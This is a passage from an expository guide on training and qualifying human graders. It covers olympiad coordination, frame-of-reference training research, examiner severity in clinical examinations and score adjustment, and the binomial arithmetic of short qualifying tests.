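Skill in arguing may affect the result too. An experienced leader who speaks fluent English can press a point that another would let go. Verhoeff, who attended the 2002 contest as an observer, had the impression that everyone wanted a fair result, but doubted that all the leaders had understood everything. Coordinators are also under some pressure to please. At the 2024 briefing, Imre Leader told them that leaders who have a pleasant coordination will call it a good olympiad even if the buses are late and the food is bad.

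Neither Verhoeff nor Chen measures how much any of this changes scores, and the effect can't be worked out from the agreed scores. If a coordinator's 2 and a leader's 5 become an agreed 3, the signed form looks the same as if both had started at 3. Organisers who adopt the method should have each side record its scores before the meeting. The differences between the two sets would show how closely independent readers agreed, and the changes made in the meeting would show whether some leaders gained more than others.

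### Why the method suits proofs

Negotiation is less of a danger with proofs than with essays, because both sides can check a claim about a proof. If a coordinator objects that one step does not follow from the last, the leader must show that it does or accept that there is a gap. Two people who disagree about an essay's style have no comparable way to settle the matter, so the more persuasive one may win. The olympiad scale also gives most weight to whether the problem was solved, which graders can check. A solved problem usually scores at least three points more than an unsolved one, while many other disputes concern only one point.

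The value of partial progress is a matter of convention. The coordinators have to decide whether the easier half of the snail problem deserves one point or two, and apply that decision to everyone. The professors in Moore's study had difficulty with a similar question, how serious an error was, and a shared scheme would probably have brought their scores closer together. It would not have removed every disagreement, because even coordinators with a scheme must judge whether a gap is a slip the contestant could have repaired or a sign that a main idea is missing. That judgement can make the difference between a 6 and a 2.

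In many other kinds of expert work, a grader cannot show that nothing is missing. Graders of research reports, for example, could still read independently and send unusual cases to one captain. But they could not define their top score as a complete proof, so they would need anchor responses to show what that score means.

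## Training graders on the anchors

Most graders don't help choose the anchors, so they never hear the arguments behind the agreed scores. Training has to convey the panel's understanding of each score in a few hours.

### A training session in order

Graders begin a session by reading the question that test takers faced and any material that came with it. It helps if they also try to answer the question, as olympiad coordinators do, because they then learn which parts are difficult.

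Next, graders study the rubric. If it scores several qualities separately, they can learn one quality at a time. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy*, Raczynski (2014) studied a Georgia writing test that gave each essay four scores from 1 to 5. Graders finished training on ideas before moving on to organization, then style, and finally conventions (command of standard English).

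Graders next study the anchors and the reasons for their scores. The Georgia graders had 18 anchors for each quality. On a few of these, three of the four experts had agreed and the fourth had chosen a neighbouring score. If three experts gave an essay a 2 and one gave it a 3, it became a 2+, which showed graders how good an essay could be and still earn only a 2. *Teaching raters to see* (2026), an article on training assessors in the health professions, also recommends comparing neighbouring levels. Seeing a strong 2 next to a weak 3 shows graders where the line between the two scores falls.

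Graders then score a practice set independently. In Georgia, graders scored ten essays for each quality and read the explanation of the correct score after each one. A trainer who wants to discuss the essays as a group should collect everyone's scores first, as in range-finding.

Comparing these scores with the consensus scores shows how often a grader missed and in which direction, but not why. On the mercantilism question, for example, a grader who gives zero to an answer with only a correct definition may have thought the definition was wrong or that the rubric required both halves. The second mistake would affect every half-complete answer the grader sees. The trainer has to ask the grader which mistake it was, so a session needs time to discuss the misses. If most of the group misses the same response in the same direction, the trainer should also ask the panel to check its score and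 annotation.

### Frame-of-reference training

Psychologists call this method frame-of-reference training. It uses examples with known scores to give graders a shared picture of what each level of performance looks like. Researchers developed it for managers who rate their employees, as an alternative to rater error training. That older training warned raters against suspicious patterns, such as giving too many high scores or giving an employee the same score on every quality.

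Those warnings could make ratings worse. In a 1980 experiment that Raczynski reviews, Bernardin and Pence randomly assigned 72 students to error training, to an early form of frame-of-reference training, or to no training. The students then rated two instructors. Those with error training gave fewer lenient ratings but were less accurate than both other groups, probably because people who try to avoid high scores also avoid deserved ones. Organisers should therefore not tell graders to use the whole scale or to aim for a certain spread of scores.

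Pulakos compared the methods again in 1984, with 108 students and 75-minute sessions. Students who received only frame-of-reference training rated videos of managers most accurately, and those who received only error training were the least accurate.

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, support the method. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) covered 29 studies of rater training, and *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) included more than four times as many. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) reports that the average gain in accuracy from frame-of-reference training was 0.83 standard deviations in the first review and 0.50 in the second. If accuracy follows a bell curve, a gain of 0.83 would put the average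 trained rater ahead of about 80% of untrained raters, and a gain of 0.50 ahead of about 69%. The two reviews used different samples and measures of accuracy, which may explain the gap. The lower figure is safer for planning because it rests on far more studies.

Training improves some kinds of accuracy more than others. Roch and colleagues found one of the largest gains in differential accuracy, which is based on the correlation between a rater's scores and the correct ones. A severe grader could therefore improve on this measure without becoming any less severe.

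Many of these experiments used students who watched short videos, and experts grading work in their own field may gain less from training. Maniar found no significant effect of training in a randomized trial with 47 surgeons (*The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*).

### Group discussion and self-study

Raczynski tested whether graders learn more by discussing the anchors as a group. He expected they would, because one grader's explanation might help the others. He randomly assigned 66 graders to six groups of eleven. All had worked on at least one earlier scoring project. Three groups met with a trainer to discuss the anchors and practice essays. Graders in the other three worked through the same materials alone and each met individually with the trainer twice. All the graders trained and graded at a scoring centre, so online delivery did not affect the result.

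Sixty-two graders finished, 32 from self-study and 30 from group training, and all scored the same 50 essays. The table converts Raczynski's estimates into the percentage of essays on which a typical grader matched the experts' score exactly.

| Quality scored | Self-study | Group training |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 71% | 71% |
| Organization | 76% | 76% |
| Style | 73% | 74% |
| Conventions | 71% | 75% |

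Only the difference in conventions was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant once Raczynski accounted for how much the experts had disagreed about each essay. Most self-study graders finished in six hours, while group training took nine. The trainers may have saved less time than the graders, because a trainer with eleven self-study graders must hold 22 individual meetings.

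The experiment cannot establish Raczynski's conclusion that the two methods are equally effective. By his calculation, it had about a two-in-three chance of detecting a medium-sized difference of half a standard deviation, and only a one-in-five chance of detecting a small one. It also had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much either method improved grading. The results do make a large advantage for group discussion unlikely, at least among graders with some experience.

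Neither method prepared graders well for borderline essays. Self-study graders matched the experts' agreed score for ideas about 79% of the time when all four experts had given the same score, but only 63% of the time when one expert had been a point away from the others. The figures for group training were almost the same. For organization, group-trained graders dropped further, from 83% to 66%, compared with 80% to 69% after self-study. Discussion did not help most with these essays, though it might be expected to. Only a quarter to a third of the anchors had divided the experts in this way, and Raczynski suggests testing whether more such anchors would help.

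### Learning from examples before the rubric

In *Rater Expertise in a Second Language Speaking Assessment*, Larry Davis tested how well experienced teachers of English could score answers with only examples to guide them. He asked 20 teachers to score recorded answers from the TOEFL speaking test, which measures the English of non-native speakers. In the first session, the teachers had scored examples but no rubric. They then received the rubric, more examples with explanations, and practice with the correct score shown after each attempt. Three more scoring sessions followed, and the study took about three weeks. The teachers scored 100 answers in each session and another 20 while describing their thoughts aloud.

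In that first session, the teachers' severity and consistency were already typical of working language tests. Training then brought their scores closer to one another and to the correct scores. In the later sessions, which gave them more experience but no further training, their accuracy kept improving slightly but little else changed.

The first result may not be due entirely to the examples. Davis had no session without them, and the teachers might have been nearly as consistent anyway after years of judging students' English. He also had no group that kept scoring without training, so some of the later improvement could have come from practice. Even so, the study suggests that experienced teachers need a rubric less than organisers might suppose, but can still learn from training.

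The more accurate and consistent teachers looked back at the examples more often and took longer to decide. They may simply have been more careful, but keeping the anchors open during grading takes little effort. Written descriptions may be a poor substitute for examples. In *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of specialist search dog handlers, a written list of benchmarks was not enough for at least some handlers, and the researchers suggest letting them see and discuss examples.

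### Novices and experienced graders

In *A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment* (2016), Yigal Attali tested how well people with little or no grading experience could score essays after very short training. He recruited 48 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They scored 20 essays on a six-point scale and saw the correct score after each one. The session took 32 minutes on average, including less than five minutes on the rubric and other materials at the start. Eighteen people scored accurately enough to continue, and 14 of them graded 100 more essays. Attali compared their scores with those of 16 graders who had at least nine months' experience and had scored thousands of essays.

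The new graders came surprisingly close to the experienced graders in accuracy. Their scores had a median correlation of 0.77 with the correct scores, compared with 0.88 for the experienced group. This comparison somewhat favours the experienced graders, because Attali calculated the correct scores by averaging their scores. The experienced graders were more consistent, with 27% unexplained variation in their scores against 34% for the new graders. But they were no more uniform in severity, which accounted for 10% of the variation in their scores and 5% in the new graders' scores.

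Selection probably explains much of this success. More than 60% of the recruits failed the screen, and even among the 14 who remained, those who had done better on the first 20 essays were usually more accurate later. Attali argues that the feedback also taught the graders what each score meant. He notes that no essay received more than three different scores from the 14 graders, a far narrower spread than in the experiment by Diederich and colleagues. But that experiment had more graders, a longer scale and no screen, so its graders would have disagreed more anyway. To separate learning from selection, Attali would have needed a similar group that scored the first 20 essays without feedback.

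A 1998 study by Weigle, which both Raczynski and Attali review, shows more directly which graders improve with training. Eight experienced and eight inexperienced graders scored essays before and after training. At first, the inexperienced graders were less consistent and varied more in severity. After training, the two groups were similar in both respects, and the 16 graders as a whole were more consistent, though they still differed in severity.

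Novices therefore seem to have the most to gain from training, especially in consistency. Experienced graders may already be consistent, as Davis's teachers were, and mainly need to learn the standard of the particular test. For both groups, organisers should expect some differences in severity to remain after training and plan to measure them.

### Feedback on practice scores

Most training combines explanation, practice and feedback, so it is hard to tell which of them works. *Rater training*, a 2017 experiment on frame-of-reference training, tested their effects separately. Repeated practice made ratings more accurate, especially when raters received feedback. Explaining the content of the standard made raters agree more with one another but not with the correct ratings. A trainer with limited time should therefore shorten the explanation before cutting the practice set.

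The explanation a grader gets after a wrong score can be brief. Attali (2020), in *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy*, ran two experiments with newly trained graders. Those who received immediate feedback on about a quarter of the responses they scored became more accurate than those who received none. The feedback was either a written explanation of the correct score or a structured form that identified the response's strengths and weaknesses. The form worked as well as the written explanation, and sometimes better. It may also be easier for experts to fill in consistently, particularly if its headings follow the rubric.

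Attali's system can also produce feedback without a panel. It collects scores and reasons for selected responses from one group of graders, then shows a summary to everyone else who scores those responses. This makes frequent feedback practical, but if the first group has misread the rubric, the other graders will learn the same misreading, so initial training should rely on consensus scores.

Wendler, Leusner and colleagues interviewed 36 trained and experienced ETS graders by telephone for *Examining the Perceived Effectiveness of Rater Feedback* (2019). The graders found feedback on accuracy useful when it was immediate, concise and specific about why a score was incorrect. They valued comments from a scoring leader however they were delivered, and less experienced graders wanted more frequent feedback. The study recorded graders' opinions and did not measure their accuracy. Attali's experiments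 support giving feedback with reasons, but they compared it with no feedback, so they do not show that graders learn less when feedback comes at the end of the day.

### Agreement and expert judgement

A common worry is that training produces agreement by making experts suppress correct judgements. An expert may see that a response contains an important insight the rubric doesn't cover, but still give it the lower consensus score because the programme counts any other score as an error.

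Some of the evidence supports this worry. In the 2017 experiment, explaining the standard increased agreement without increasing accuracy. After training that included specific instructions on topic development, Davis's teachers talked more about how speakers developed their topic, so training can change what graders pay attention to. Measures of accuracy can also hide the problem, because graders who learn a panel's mistake from its anchors will appear more accurate.

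But some of what training removes is bias, such as the influence of a grader's attitude to foreign accents. *The effect of training and rater differences on oral proficiency assessment* (2019) examined how graders' backgrounds and attitudes affected their scores for spoken language. The strongest predictor was whether the graders were native speakers. Brief online training greatly reduced these effects in a subsample of very severe and very lenient graders. Graders chosen for extreme scores tend to score less extremely the next time even without training, so the true effect of training may be smaller.

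Attali's first study also tested how well graders' scores predicted each test taker's results on a second essay and a test of reading and verbal reasoning. This comparison didn't depend only on the consensus score for the essay being graded. If long training had made the experienced graders ignore signs of ability, their scores should have predicted these other results less well than the novices' scores did. Attali found no significant difference between the groups, though with only 30 graders he could have missed a small one. The experienced group had also set the scores for the second essay, which may have favored that group. The result is mild evidence that training does not make graders ignore signs of ability, but it also suggests that matching the consensus more closely does not make scores better predictors of a person's other work.

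When an expert is right about a flaw in the rubric, the correction should apply to every response. If one grader quietly credits an insight the rubric neglects, only the test takers assigned to that grader benefit. Experts therefore need a way to challenge the rubric during training. *Workplace-based assessment*, a study of how assessors judge trainees at work, suggests that training often disappoints because it ignores the ideas of good performance that assessors already have. Frame-of-reference training can bring out these ideas by having graders explain and discuss their methods.

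Discussing the anchors with graders can improve the standard only if the panel is still willing to change it. An organiser with a small group of highly qualified graders should hold the first training session before the anchors are final, record each objection with the grader's reasons, and have the panel rule on it. After that, graders should apply the panel's decision even if they disagree, and report any new problem instead of adjusting their own scores to correct for it.

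## Whether training corrects severe and lenient clinical examiners

In a clinical examination, a senior clinician watches a candidate deal with a patient, or an actor playing one, and scores the performance as it happens. The usual format is the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which candidates move through a circuit of short stations, each with its own task. The examiners have often judged junior colleagues for years and have settled views about what a competent one does. Of all examiners, they are therefore the most similar to a panel of professionals who must all apply one standard.

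Training made essay graders more consistent but left some differences in severity. With clinical examiners, the evidence that it helps at all is weaker.

### How much severity affects results

PACES is the clinical part of the MRCP(UK), an examination British doctors take before specialist training in internal medicine. Two examiners watch every encounter and mark it independently. They see the same candidate, patient and task, so a steady difference between their marks must come from the examiners. McManus and colleagues (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, analysed 142,030 marks that 1,259 examiners gave to 10,145 candidates. Examiners changed partners over the years, so the researchers could place all of them on one scale of severity, even those who had never worked together.

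Differences in examiners' severity accounted for 12% of the systematic variation in marks, differences between candidates for 87%, and differences between stations for 1%. Severity followed a bell curve, with most examiners near the middle and the most severe ("hawks") and most lenient ("doves") at the ends. Adjusting the marks for severity changed 4.1% of results, so that 263 candidates who had failed would have passed and 156 who had passed would have failed.

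Examiners account for a larger share of the variation in other studies. PLAB2, a test for doctors who qualified abroad and want to work in Britain's National Health Service, has one examiner per station. In an analysis of 313,593 PLAB2 station results, examiners accounted for 7.9% of the variation in overall grades and candidates for only 9.5%. About 76% was unexplained. The PACES percentages leave out unexplained variation. Calculated the same way, the examiners' share in PLAB2 would be about a third, nearly three times the figure for PACES.

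Part of the remaining gap may come from the design. PACES examiners see the patients and agree on marking criteria with their partner before the candidates arrive, which probably brings their marks closer together. The share of variation due to examiners also depends on the candidates, because the same differences in examiner severity make up more of the variation when candidates are similar in ability. Ratings from ordinary hospital work produce the highest figures. Santen and colleagues (2021) attributed about half of the variation in American students' ratings to the raters, but supervisors on a ward see different parts of a student's work, so some of this variation may reflect real differences in what the student did.

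### What the training trials found

*Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies and found no consistent benefit. The table shows three controlled comparisons from that review, one each by Newble, Weitz and Watari and their colleagues. It also shows a randomized trial by Cook and colleagues of the mini-CEX, a form for rating a trainee's encounter with a patient, and the largest trial so far, *Determining the influence of video-based benchmarking (VBB) on examiner variability* (Yeates, Edwards and colleagues, 2026).

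| Trial | Examiners | Training compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newble, 1980 | 18 | None, 30 minutes or 2.5 hours | No significant gain in agreement after two months |
| Cook, 2009 | 31 | Workshop or none | Agreement rose from 0.40 to 0.43 with training and from 0.43 to 0.53 without it |
| Weitz, 2014 | 21 | 90-minute workshop or none | No measurable gain in accuracy; trained examiners were more severe |
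| Watari, 2023 | 36 | Two 90-minute online discussions or an explanation of the rubric | Greater accuracy at once and a month later |
| Yeates and colleagues, 2026 | 171 | 35 minutes with benchmark videos or none | No overall gain in agreement or accuracy |

Yeates and his co-workers designed their trial, Align, to avoid two likely weaknesses of ordinary training, which uses general examples and often takes place weeks before the examination. Examiners from 12 British medical schools trained on the same station they were about to score, immediately before scoring it. They watched benchmark videos of one borderline and one excellent student discussing asthma treatment with a patient. After scoring each video, they read an expert panel's score and reasons, then discussed both for ten minutes. They then scored two new videos from the station. The control group scored the new videos without having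 seen the benchmark videos.

The trained examiners' scores were no closer together than the control group's. The median distance from the group's average was 3.0 points for trained examiners and 2.5 for the control group, on a scale that runs to 27, and the difference was not statistically significant. But training did affect pass-fail decisions on the weaker performance, which the panel had narrowly failed. Trained examiners failed it more often than the control group (37% against 21%), although nearly two-thirds of them still passed it. They also failed the good performance more often (11% against 6%). This difference could easily be chance, but it is also possible that training made examiners more willing to fail students in general.

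Align also reports that training helped outliers, the 60 examiners whose first score was far from the average. On the borderline video, the median distance from the average was 3.0 points for trained outliers and 4.7 for untrained ones. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of training. The first video that trained examiners scored was a benchmark, but the control group's first video was one of the two test videos, so the extreme scores that made control examiners outliers could also count in their results. Trained outliers were measured on new videos, and people selected for one extreme score tend to score less extremely on later videos even without training.

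Byrne, Soskova and colleagues (2016), in *A pilot study of marking accuracy and mental workload*, tested one medical school's routine examiner training. The training had run for four years, and staff and participants considered it highly effective. New examiners heard an hour-long talk, then scored four videos against a checklist, with feedback after each. Their errors did not shrink significantly from the first video to the fourth (p = 0.547). The median error was 4 marks out of 57, and the largest was 15. The study had no untrained group, and everyone had heard the talk before scoring the first video, so it tested only the practice and feedback. With only 20 examiners, it could also have missed a modest improvement.

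Examiners became more accurate when they saw the same scenario a second time, but the improvement did not carry over to a different scenario. Watari's trial fits this pattern, because the physical therapists trained on the same physical examination that they later scored. Even in that trial, training did not help therapists who were already accurate.

### Training can make examiners more severe

Several studies found that training changed the level of examiners' scores more clearly than their accuracy. Pell and colleagues (2008) compared marks from a real 12-station examination and found that examiners who had taken a half-day course gave lower marks than those who had not. They did not compare either group's marks with an agreed standard, so the trained examiners may have been more accurate or simply harsher. Weitz and colleagues also found that examiners became more severe, but when they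 compared the scores with those of experts, they found no gain in accuracy. In a study by Preusche and colleagues (2012), examiners who had attended a three-hour workshop failed more candidates and varied more in their scores than untrained examiners.

Organisers should therefore avoid training only part of a panel. If only newcomers take the course, the training may create a gap in severity between them and established examiners.

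Training also makes examiners more confident, whether or not they improve. Confidence rose slightly in Align. Among the doctors who attended Cook's workshop, it rose from 3.8 to 4.4 on a six-point scale, although their agreement had not improved relative to the control group. Examiners' reports that a session helped are therefore poor evidence that it improved their grading.

### Trials that found a benefit

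Vergis, Leung and Roberston (2020), in *Rater Training in Medical Education*, found 14 controlled or before-and-after studies of training for physicians. Four reported a benefit, but only two of those found better scoring; the other two were about the quality of written reports on trainees. In one of the scoring studies, by van der Vleuten and colleagues, an hour of training made doctors more accurate at using a checklist to score videos.

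The other was a randomized trial by Holmboe and colleagues, published in 2004, in which internal medicine physicians took a four-day course on the mini-CEX. Vergis and colleagues consider it the only high-quality study of the 14 and report that trained physicians agreed better with one another for eight months. The Align researchers are less favourable, reporting that the training made the physicians stricter but had little effect on the range of their scores. Both could be true, since agreement statistics also depend on whether examiners rank performances alike.

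A more recent randomized trial, reported in Kogan, Dine and colleagues' *Can Rater Training Improve the Quality and Accuracy of Workplace-Based Assessment*, also found an improvement. The trial mainly examined the comments that supervisors write, and measured the accuracy of their ratings as a secondary aim. Supervisors received six hours of training over three months, first in in-person workshops and then online. According to Yeates and colleagues, differences between assessors fell moderately.

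### Why examiners change so little

Thampy and his co-authors found no consistent relation between the length of training and its effect, although the courses of four days and three months suggest that most training is too short. Van der Vleuten's examiners improved after an hour, and Newble's did no better after 2.5 hours than after 30 minutes. Longer courses may work better because they contain more examples and give examiners time to use them, in which case adding hours of lectures would achieve little.

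Weak reference standards are a second possible cause. In Byrne's study, three tutors designed the training and also decided the correct marks, and the checklist did not describe a middling performance. In Align, 11 experts discussed the borderline test video and then gave it scores from 10 to 21. The researchers used the average, 15, as the correct score. A range-finding panel for an essay test would normally drop a response if its members disagreed this much. When experts are so divided, an examiner who misses their average by three points has not clearly made a mistake.

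A doubtful standard can explain why examiners' scores did not move closer to the panel's, but it does not fully explain why they did not move closer to one another, because examiners who all adopted the same wrong standard would still agree more. Some examiners may not have adopted the standard at all. Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment*, interviewed 16 examiners who had compared their scores with a panel's. Some changed their standard, while others dismissed the panel's score, particularly if they found the reasons for it unconvincing. Examiners who knew the panel's score before watching the video also thought less about the performance, so organisers should reveal it only after examiners have committed to their own scores.

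This points to the third explanation, that experts have stable personal standards. In PACES, examiners' severity persisted for years even though the examination selects, trains and monitors them. McManus and colleagues estimated severity separately from two sets of sittings at least a year apart. The two estimates correlated at between 0.34 and 0.47, depending on how many candidates the examiners had seen. Because the estimates were imprecise, the correlation would have been only about 0.6 even if no examiner had changed. The researchers conclude that severity is stable over a year or two, though on these figures some examiners probably did change. Examiners who had seen more candidates were very slightly more severe, so experience did not make them more lenient.

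Personal standards probably explain more of the disappointing results than the other two causes, because they would also account for the weak effect of short courses and for examiners' willingness to reject a panel's score. The trials don't prove this, because most were small, and Align was designed to detect a 30% reduction in the differences between examiners, so it could have missed a smaller one. A short session of station-specific examples still seems worthwhile for pass-fail decisions, if organisers also plan for the differences in severity that remain.

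### Pairing examiners and spreading candidates

If severe examiners remain severe, organisers can pair them with lenient ones so that their effects cancel out, as McManus and colleagues suggest. The candidate's result is then based on the marks the examiners actually gave, which is easier to defend to someone who has failed than a mark altered by a formula.

Pairing severe examiners with lenient ones requires a good estimate of each examiner's severity, which takes a lot of marking. After an examiner had seen 50 PACES candidates, the margin of error on the estimate was still slightly larger than the typical difference between one examiner and the average. After 200 candidates, it had fallen to about half that difference. Pairing examiners who have marked too few candidates could put two severe ones together.

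It is simpler to spread each candidate over many examiners. PACES candidates meet ten, each of whom gives one or two of the 14 marks. Each mark runs from 1 to 4, and a candidate needs a total of 41 to pass. An examiner who marked everyone one grade too low would lower a candidate's total by one or two points. If all ten did so, the total would fall by 14. Spreading the marks among examiners is one reason why adjustment changed so few results. *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners* (McManus, Elder and Dacre, 2013) later compared each examiner with everyone who had marked alongside them. By a strict statistical test, only 61 of 1,790 examiners were clearly severe or lenient.

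With a fixed number of examiners, it is better in theory to place one at each station and add stations, because candidates are tested on more tasks. But nobody can then tell directly whether low marks came from a severe examiner or weak candidates. When the 2013 researchers reanalysed their data using only one examiner per station, they risked falsely identifying examiners as biased or severe. A panel that mostly uses single graders should therefore have some of the work graded twice, changing the pairs often enough to link all the graders, directly or through shared partners.

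### Comparing examiners through common videos

Having several examiners score each candidate does not help when all the examiners in one group are stricter than those in another. Large examinations run several circuits at once, and a candidate meets only the examiners on one of them. Yeates, Cope and Hawarden (2019), in *Developing a video-based method to compare and adjust examiner effects*, point out that averaging over examiners is fair only if the groups apply the same standard overall. The Keele groups described earlier applied different standards, even though each score was an average across 12 stations.

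Yeates and his co-workers deal with this by having every group score some of the same work, as they did with the filmed students at Keele. Examiners score the films for their own station as well as the candidates in front of them. *Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)* (Yeates, Maluf and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to a 16-station examination held at different sites. *Inter-school variations in the standard of examiners' graduation-level OSCE judgements* describes the method's use in a six-station examination at four medical schools, each with two circuits.

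Examiners don't have to score the films on the day of the exam. At Keele, those who scored them online over the following three weeks gave similar marks to those who scored them between live candidates, and they did not become less accurate as the weeks passed. The method compares groups of examiners with one another, so it needs no consensus scores, but it shows only which group is stricter, not which is right. An expert panel's scores for the films would show which is right, if the panel could agree on them.

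### Adjusting the scores

Once organisers know how severe examiners are, they can adjust each candidate's score to what examiners of average severity would have given. This adjustment does not correct for an examiner who is harsh on one kind of task and generous on another.

Adjustment depends on connections between examiners. A single sitting of PACES did not provide enough of them, and the researchers concluded that they probably needed three sittings. Candidates cannot easily wait months for later sittings before getting their results. Common videos avoid this delay because they connect the groups within one sitting.

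The corrections are also small compared with the other uncertainty in a score. A PACES candidate with 41 marks could plausibly have deserved anything from 35 to 47, and that estimate leaves out some sources of error. The 419 changed results therefore show how often the choice of examiners determined a close decision, but not that the original results were wrong. An organiser might prefer to use this information to send borderline cases to another examiner.

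Adjusting scores can also conflict with training. McManus and colleagues argue that an examination which adjusts scores should not tell examiners that they are severe or lenient, because their scores become harder to adjust if they try to compensate. This makes sense where organisers have years of marks for each examiner. Organisers of a new panel have no such record to disrupt, so feedback does less harm, but they should estimate severity only from scores given after the feedback.

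### Misalignment between parallel circuits

Pairing and adjustment both treat severity as one number per examiner. Homer (2025), in *Going beyond hawks and doves*, argues that this is too simple when examiners score a performance in two ways. PLAB2 examiners give an overall grade from 0 to 3 and separate marks with a maximum total of 12, and the examination uses the relation between the two to set each station's pass mark. One examiner may give weak candidates more marks than a colleague would for the same grade, and strong candidates fewer, so neither examiner is simply severe or lenient.

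In Homer's view, the important question for candidates is whether those on another circuit faced the same pattern of scoring. To measure this, he takes the two examiners who ran the same station in parallel, draws the line that best relates marks to grades for each, and calculates the area between the lines as a percentage of the whole graph. The median across 10,226 pairs was 5.7%, and the lines crossed in 56% of pairs. In one station that the organisers removed, the figure was 22.6%. Candidates there with the same grade received about two more marks from one examiner than from the other, and nine whom the stricter examiner had graded satisfactory would have failed the station.

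A large area can be a false alarm. Another station had an area of 27.5% mainly because all but one of its 61 candidates failed, so the lines extended far beyond the actual scores. Homer therefore advises looking at the graph before acting on the number.

Examiner misalignment tended to fall between 2016 and 2024. Over that period, PLAB2 improved its examiner training, its calibration on the morning of the examination, its scoring descriptions, its feedback and its yearly appraisals. The decline suggests that sustained improvements like these can bring examiners closer together, but it doesn't show how much of the change was due to training.

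The measure can also miss ordinary severity. Suppose one examiner would give a performance a satisfactory grade and 8 marks, while a colleague would give it a borderline grade and 6. If both relate marks to grades in the same way, their lines coincide and the area is zero, although the second examiner is stricter on both scores. This is probably common, because examiners' severity on the two scores correlated at 0.76 in the analysis of 313,593 PLAB2 results. Organisers can detect it only if both examiners score some of the same performances.

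## Qualifying tests before live grading

Some graders finish training without having learned the standard, and graders' confidence does not reliably show who has learned it. A qualifying test checks their scoring directly, before their scores count. Many programmes call it a calibration test because, as McCaffrey and colleagues explain, it also brings graders' decisions back into line with the rubric and with one another.

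### Choosing the responses

The qualifying test should cover every score, or at least the common ones, and the kinds of responses that graders will see in live grading. McCaffrey and colleagues also recommend using consensus scores as the answer key rather than one senior grader's scores.

No single score should dominate the test, or a grader could pass by giving that score to every response. Even a balanced set of ten responses has only two for each score on a five-point scale. A grader who gives both 5s a 4 and scores the rest correctly gets eight out of ten, and passes without recognising any top-scoring work.

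Results from Massachusetts suggest that graders can pass a qualifying test and still often misjudge high-scoring essays. The state education department's *2023 Next-Generation MCAS and MCAS-Alt Technical Report* compares graders' scores with the agreed scores of seeded essays on ten questions. For the development of ideas, graders matched the agreed score on 74% to 89% of essays, depending on the question. On eight of the ten questions, however, they matched it less than 60% of the time when the agreed score was 4, the highest or second-highest score. All these graders had passed a qualifying test. Organisers should therefore check a candidate's results for each score as well as the total. If the top scores matter most, the test should contain a larger share of top-scoring essays than live work does.

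Massachusetts fills its qualifying sets with clear, typical examples. A grader who misses one has probably misunderstood something, so failures are easier to interpret. Clear examples also make the test easier than live grading, so someone who gets 70% on the test will probably do worse in live grading.

The qualifying test can use responses to a different question from the one graders will mark, if the rubric is general and graders need no special knowledge of the content. This saves work in an essay examination with many similar questions. It would not suit an olympiad, where each problem has its own marking scheme.

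### Pass marks and second attempts

To pass, a grader must usually match the agreed score exactly on a minimum number of responses and stay within a limit on discrepant scores, which are two or more points away from the agreed score. The table gives the rules for Massachusetts in 2023 and for a programme that tested about 1.7 million students in 11 American states and territories in 2017. The second set comes from *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022), a study of that programme's graders.

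| Who takes the test | Exact matches needed | Discrepant scores allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts graders | 7 of 10 | 1 |
| Massachusetts scoring leaders | 8 of 10 | 1 |
| Graders in the 11-state programme | 7 of 10 | 0 |

Graders in both programmes could qualify on either of two sets. In Massachusetts, graders who scored essays for both ideas and conventions had to reach the pass mark on each. The 11-state study covered short answers scored from 0 to 2, so a discrepant score meant a 0 for an answer that deserved a 2, or the reverse.

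Under the MCAS specifications, a grader who fails the first set reviews those ten responses with a trainer against the rubric and the anchors, then takes the second set. A grader who fails again may not score that question, but the rule does not bar them from trying to qualify on another. The rule is still in force, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, a public guide updated in September 2025. McCaffrey and colleagues also mention dismissing the grader from the scoring session or requiring more training before a later attempt.

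A pass mark of 70% is hard to justify. *Rater Performance Standards for Classroom Observation Instruments*, an article about people who score teachers' lessons, argues that pass marks are an inadequate substitute for an explicit standard of how accurate and consistent scoring must be. An organiser could instead work out how many pass-fail decisions would change if graders were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and set the pass mark accordingly.

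### How often a short test is wrong

Chance has a large effect on a test of ten responses. Suppose a grader has the same probability p of matching the key on every response, and that a miss on one response does not make a miss on another more likely. The probability of exactly k matches in ten is then:

**P(k) = C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k)**

Here C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from ten. For a grader who is right 80% of the time, the probabilities of seven, eight, nine and ten matches are 0.201, 0.302, 0.268 and 0.107. These add up to 0.88, so this grader fails about one time in eight. A grader who is right only 60% of the time passes with probability 0.38.

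A second attempt helps the weaker grader much more than the better one. If the attempts are independent, the probability of failing both is the square of the probability of failing one. The better grader's chance of passing therefore rises from 0.88 to 0.99, and the weaker grader's from 0.38 to 0.62.

| Test | Grader right 80% of the time | Grader right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 responses, pass mark 7 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
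| Two attempts at 10, pass mark 7 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Two attempts at 10, pass mark 7, then 8 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| 20 responses, pass mark 14 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| 30 responses, pass mark 21 | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| 75 responses, pass mark 53 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

Allowing two attempts, each on a different set of ten responses, uses as many pre-scored responses as one test of 20 but keeps out far fewer weak graders. In a hypothetical pool of 100 candidates, 80 are right 80% of the time and 20 are right 60% of the time. Two attempts at ten responses would pass about 79 of the better graders and 12 of the weaker ones, so weak graders would make up 14% of the panel. A single test of 20 would pass about 73 of the better graders and 5 of the weaker ones, reducing the weak share to 6%. However, it would also reject seven good graders through bad luck, compared with one under the two-attempt rule.

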